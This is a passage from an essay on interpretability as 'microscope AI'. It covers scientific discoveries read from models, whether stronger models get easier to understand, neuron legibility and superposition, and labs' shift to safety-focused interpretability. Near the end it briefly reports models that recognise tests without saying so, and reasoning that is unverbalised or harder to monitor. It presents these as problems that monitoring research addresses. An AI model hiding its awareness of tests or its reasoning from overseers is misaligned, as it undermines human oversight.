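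*The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025), a later study involving two members of that team, had a more useful result. The researchers examined a simplified version of the network to see why it outperformed physicists' formulas. Besides the smooth terms that physicists use, the network had learned small corrections that were nearly equal to F(Z) + G(N), where F depends only on the number of protons, Z, and G only on the number of neutrons, N. The physicist Robert Jaffe and his collaborators had made the same observation in 1969, based on a paper Jaffe wrote as a student at Princeton, but nuclear physicists seem to have forgotten it.

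Because of this split, physicists can correct the predicted mass of a nucleus using only neighbouring nuclei with the same Z or the same N, since diagonal neighbours add nothing. Applying this to the best conventional model cut its typical error from 0.28 to under 0.12 MeV (a unit of energy), slightly better than the 0.13 MeV of the AI model that started the work. This is close to what Olah had in mind, because the improved method no longer contains a neural network. But the knowledge was old, and the team tested the method only on nuclei with measured masses. Physicists mostly need predictions for unstable nuclei that nobody has measured yet.

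The best candidate for new knowledge comes from medicine. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, examines Pleiades, a model made by Prima Mente that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers expected the model to rely mostly on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that it instead relied mostly on nine features, all strongly correlated with the length of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

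The team then built a simple statistical model that used only fragment lengths. They chose its inputs with data from 81 people and tested it on 25 others from a separate study. The model had a 0.78 probability of ranking a random patient above a random person without the disease, where chance would give 0.5. On the same measure, methylation alone scored 0.55, and fragment length, methylation and cell-type signals together scored 0.84.

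With only 25 people in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. These intervals overlap so much that more data could easily change the ranking. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, and reports that tests on larger groups are under way. For now, the result is better described as a promising hypothesis that the same team has tested once on new patients and that still needs an independent test. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page makes a stronger claim, calling it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

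Other attempts have been less successful. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews several of them. Researchers found familiar biological concepts in protein models, but in models of single cells, the circuits they found reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. In another study, a model predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's laws. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that people should build explanations into training. They are arguing for their own design, but the planetary example is a serious problem for Olah's claim that understanding a model implies understanding its data, because even perfect tools would have revealed only shortcuts that happen to fit the orbits.

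*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) sensibly treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis, which researchers then test with new data or experiments, if possible without using the model. Microscope AI then saves scientists time in deciding what to test.

### Can microscopes compete with agents?

Olah did not expect them to, so he mostly bet on the other uses of interpretability. He largely agreed with "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", an essay by the writer Gwern, which argues that tools tend to become agents because a system that acts on its own is more useful than one that must wait for people to act on its advice.

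Olah still had some hope that the field might turn away from agents as part of the wider reform he wanted. Hubinger also described a scenario in which it doesn't. If the largest AI coalition had a strong lead and very good interpretability tools, it might be able to stick with microscope AI for quite some time. It could use that time to learn how to align agents or to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The plan depends on the lead lasting longer than the research takes, and a coalition can't know in advance how long either will be.

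In 2020 Hubinger considered separately how much a microscope would cost to make and how useful it would be. Given the success of language models such as GPT-2, he expected that training good predictors would probably be affordable, but the cost of extracting their knowledge was still unknown. He thought usefulness was perhaps the biggest uncertainty. A microscope can't control a robot, or make thousands of small decisions that aren't worth hiring a person to make. It might do well where a few decisions matter a lot, as in running a company or directing AI research, because keeping a human in charge then adds little expense. People could also use what they learned from a microscope to build other systems safely.

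Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that the idea fails even before it reaches the market. In his view, people can already find written-down facts with a search engine, while discovering new ones takes experiments or active exploration, so the system would have to be an agent. As for facts that are only implicit in the data, he thought that a model able to work them out without exploring would have to be so capable that it was dangerous, and that reading them from its weights would be too hard anyway. He doubted that anyone could learn category theory by reverse-engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.

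The nuclear and Alzheimer's results count against the third part of this argument. Both patterns were implicit in the data, and researchers found them in specialised models that nobody would call dangerous. AlphaZero partly answers the second part, since it explored on a simulated chessboard and people could study the results without letting it act in the world. But most of the world has no such simulator. A biologist who wants to know whether short DNA fragments come from dying brain cells has to run an experiment, and reading a model's internals can only help them choose which one.

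Segerie's doubts about the weights look stronger in mathematics, where people have learned of AI's discoveries from its outputs. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao discussed a counterexample found with the AI model Fable. It shows that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. People could therefore check the answer without trusting the model or knowing how it had found it.

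A microscope adds little when an output can be checked like this, except perhaps by showing how the model produced it. It is more useful in medicine, where an answer doesn't come with a proof. A doctor who learns only that a model has flagged a patient can do little to check the result. Once researchers know that the model relies on fragment length, they can measure the fragments directly in other patients.

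## Whether stronger models become easier to understand

Every use Olah saw for interpretability depends on how hard a model is to understand, which may change as models get stronger. He drew a curve of his guess at how easily people can interpret models at each level of capability. As Hubinger described it in the 2019 post, the curve starts high, dips, climbs to a peak at around human level and then falls.

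The simplest models are easy to understand. A linear regression that predicts house prices multiplies each fact about a house by a number and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much an extra bedroom adds. Somewhat stronger models are much messier. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. For example, a small network might respond to brown fur where a larger one would have a dog detector. Concepts become crisper as capacity grows, until the model passes human level and starts using alien abstractions, which are still crisp but are concepts people don't have.

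Olah's main evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He later added smaller networks that read handwritten digits to the comparison. A model with no hidden layer, meaning no neurons between the pixels and the answer, is easy to understand. A model with one hidden layer is very hard to understand, and large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier than that. He said these observations were not rigorous or systematic, and he called the curve a vague idea that might not be true.

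Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human, would sit on the curve. Olah replied that he could only speculate without studying it, but that it must have concepts Go players lack. Studying even ordinary image classifiers had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still grasp AlphaGo Zero's concepts with effort. He expected the ideas on the curve's downward slope to be extremely useful to people who learned them, but increasingly hard to learn. The results from the grandmasters who learned a little from AlphaZero are consistent with this, though one study of four players can't establish a trend.

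Hubinger thought the final decline in interpretability might occur only because a human is interpreting the model. With an amplified overseer, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high level. Rohin Shah had reached a similar view before hearing of Olah's. Shah guessed that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts that people understand, and that people should delegate to these systems the job of overseeing much stronger ones.

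### Tests on vision and language models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could understand individual units in nine image classifiers. The oldest, InceptionV1 (listed as GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. For each unit, a crowd worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The experiment covered 767 units and involved more than 1,900 people.

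When the examples were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and their accuracy differed little between models. They did worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Units were also no clearer in models that made more human-like decisions, which is evidence against Olah's idea that better models have more recognisable concepts.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images with two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly but understood little about its general behaviour.

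The comparison leaves out AlexNet, so it doesn't contradict Olah's original observation. But it suggests that the improvement in interpretability he expected stopped with InceptionV1, at least for single units. The tools may also explain part of what he saw, because researchers had mostly tuned the standard method for visualising units on GoogLeNet.

OpenAI did the comparable early work on language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on passages of text and the neuron's activity on them. It then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and closer predictions scored higher. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored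 poorly.

The method did worse on larger models. OpenAI suggested that their later layers might be harder to explain, and that some neurons might represent single concepts that people have no words for. Finding such concepts in GPT-2 would be evidence against Olah's curve, which places them in models above human level, because GPT-2 is far below it. But explanations improved when a stronger model wrote them, and humans still wrote better ones than GPT-4, so the low scores may reflect GPT-4's limits as an explainer as much as the difficulty of understanding GPT-2.

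*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a LessWrong post, questioned whether the curve applies to language models at all. A commenter suggested changing what the vertical axis measures. People can understand nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. If the axis showed the total capability that people understand, the curve might still dip and then rise, even though people understand a smaller share of what larger models do.

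### Clear concepts without clear neurons

Both 2023 studies looked at single neurons. By then, many researchers doubted that neurons were the right unit to study because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A model could then have a clear concept of a car without having a single neuron that represents cars.

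Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, the two neurons' activity is (1, 0). A later layer can check for each feature by taking the dot product of this activity with the feature's direction, which gives 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for the other two. The network then sets negative results to zero, which correctly leaves only the first feature.

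If the first two features occur together, the activity is (1/2, √3/2), and each feature reads as 1/2 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron's activity goes up for one feature and down for the other two, and the three may have nothing in common. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

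Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this by recovering the separate features, most of which are zero at any moment. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the approach from OpenAI's study to these features, using language models to explain millions of them.

A plausible explanation doesn't prove that the network has learned anything, though. Researchers have also run sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and common scores often failed to distinguish those models from trained ones. One possible reason is that text already contains many overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but a good average score alone doesn't show this.

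Nick Cammarata, who had helped put superposition forward, has since changed his mind about it. His 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire, returns to a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He argues that they misinterpreted it, because nothing later in the network reads that combination. He blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on flaws in its architecture. At first his team found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

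He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is fairly direct evidence about the dip in Olah's curve and counts against his explanation. A lack of capacity seems to have made the concepts broader rather than confused, and much of the confusion came from the design.

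More surprisingly, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. He thinks most neurons that appear to mix several jobs started with one and added related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

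By contrast, Cammarata says that OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Stronger models can't be credited with the whole difference, because the tools have improved and the two figures measure different things. He also warns that his percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive. Goodfire therefore also has a commercial stake in the claim.

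He has some support from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, individual facts were still spread over many neurons.

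### Turning a network into readable code

Olah also wanted to explain what a network computes, which even a complete list of what each neuron responds to wouldn't do. According to Hubinger, his belief that such an explanation is possible was one of his biggest differences from others in AI safety. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, and Olah pictured doing the reverse, turning a trained network back into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the network, and people willing to inspect every neuron could produce it.

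Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code behaved identically to the network or only captured its important elements. Dai doubted that it could be identical, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Dai also asked whether anyone had tried the idea on a toy network of about 100 neurons.

Gabriel Goh answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree. His working definition was that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. It could round the weights or drop those that make no difference, but it could not merely approximate the original. Goh didn't think continuous quantities were an obstacle, because people already understand many numerical algorithms. The team was already trying to produce such a version of a fairly sophisticated vision model.

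This standard is demanding, but it can miss rare misbehaviour that matters for safety, because accuracy is an average over test cases. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a replacement that leaves out the misbehaviour will score about as well as one that includes it.

Current methods are far from meeting even Goh's standard on large language models. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a "replacement model" for an 18-layer language model. The researchers replaced its multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one word position at a time, with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. They could then draw a graph of the features that led to a particular output. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the method, *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts. The graphs also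 take the original's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to some words and not others.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models readable from the start by training small language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that a simple task didn't need, such as closing a string in Python with the right type of quotation mark. What remained was often small enough for a person to follow. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, which gives some support to the rising part of Olah's curve. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao's team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

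A rough version of Hubinger's amplified overseer now also exists. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Hubinger co-wrote, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

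Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are faithful or easy to read, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions also cover only what a model represents at one moment, which is much less than readable code for its whole computation. They help with auditing, but they don't show whether Olah's curve keeps rising when the reader is an AI.

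### How far understanding can go

In his review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan wrote that the strongest argument against this research was that it might be too hard. Even if a model's concepts are easy to understand, they may be hard to recover from its weights. People understand each other's concepts quite well, yet neuroscientists struggle to find those concepts in the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Filan also pointed out that when researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. He took this as a sign that they didn't really know what the neurons represented.

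He didn't expect the Clarity team's approach to scale either, because it involved inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand. That objection is weaker now that language models can write the explanations. His main point still holds, and the gap between Anthropic's replacement model and the original illustrates it well.

Ben Pace thought people's views on this came largely from their own research experience. Olah had made a lot of progress and saw no reason in principle for it to stop, whereas Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had made little and saw no reason to expect full understanding. Olah agreed with this description of his optimism. He said critics always told him the next kind of model would be different because it was very large, or used language, or planned. He thought this concern was reasonable, but he remembered that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible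 to really understand vision models. His own first three years or so had included many dead ends, and he said the beauty of the partial answers probably motivated him more than optimism did.

Olah was right not to dismiss language models, and researchers have since learned a good deal about them. But progress in understanding parts of a network is weak evidence that anyone will understand a whole one, and two of the leading teams no longer treat complete understanding as their main goal.

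Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, and that they now measure their progress with experiments. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the change was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested. Earlier that year, he had said that models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, but that partial understanding would still be useful.

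Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words.

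Much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, stronger models will be harder to understand from what they write, and developers will depend more on reading their internals.
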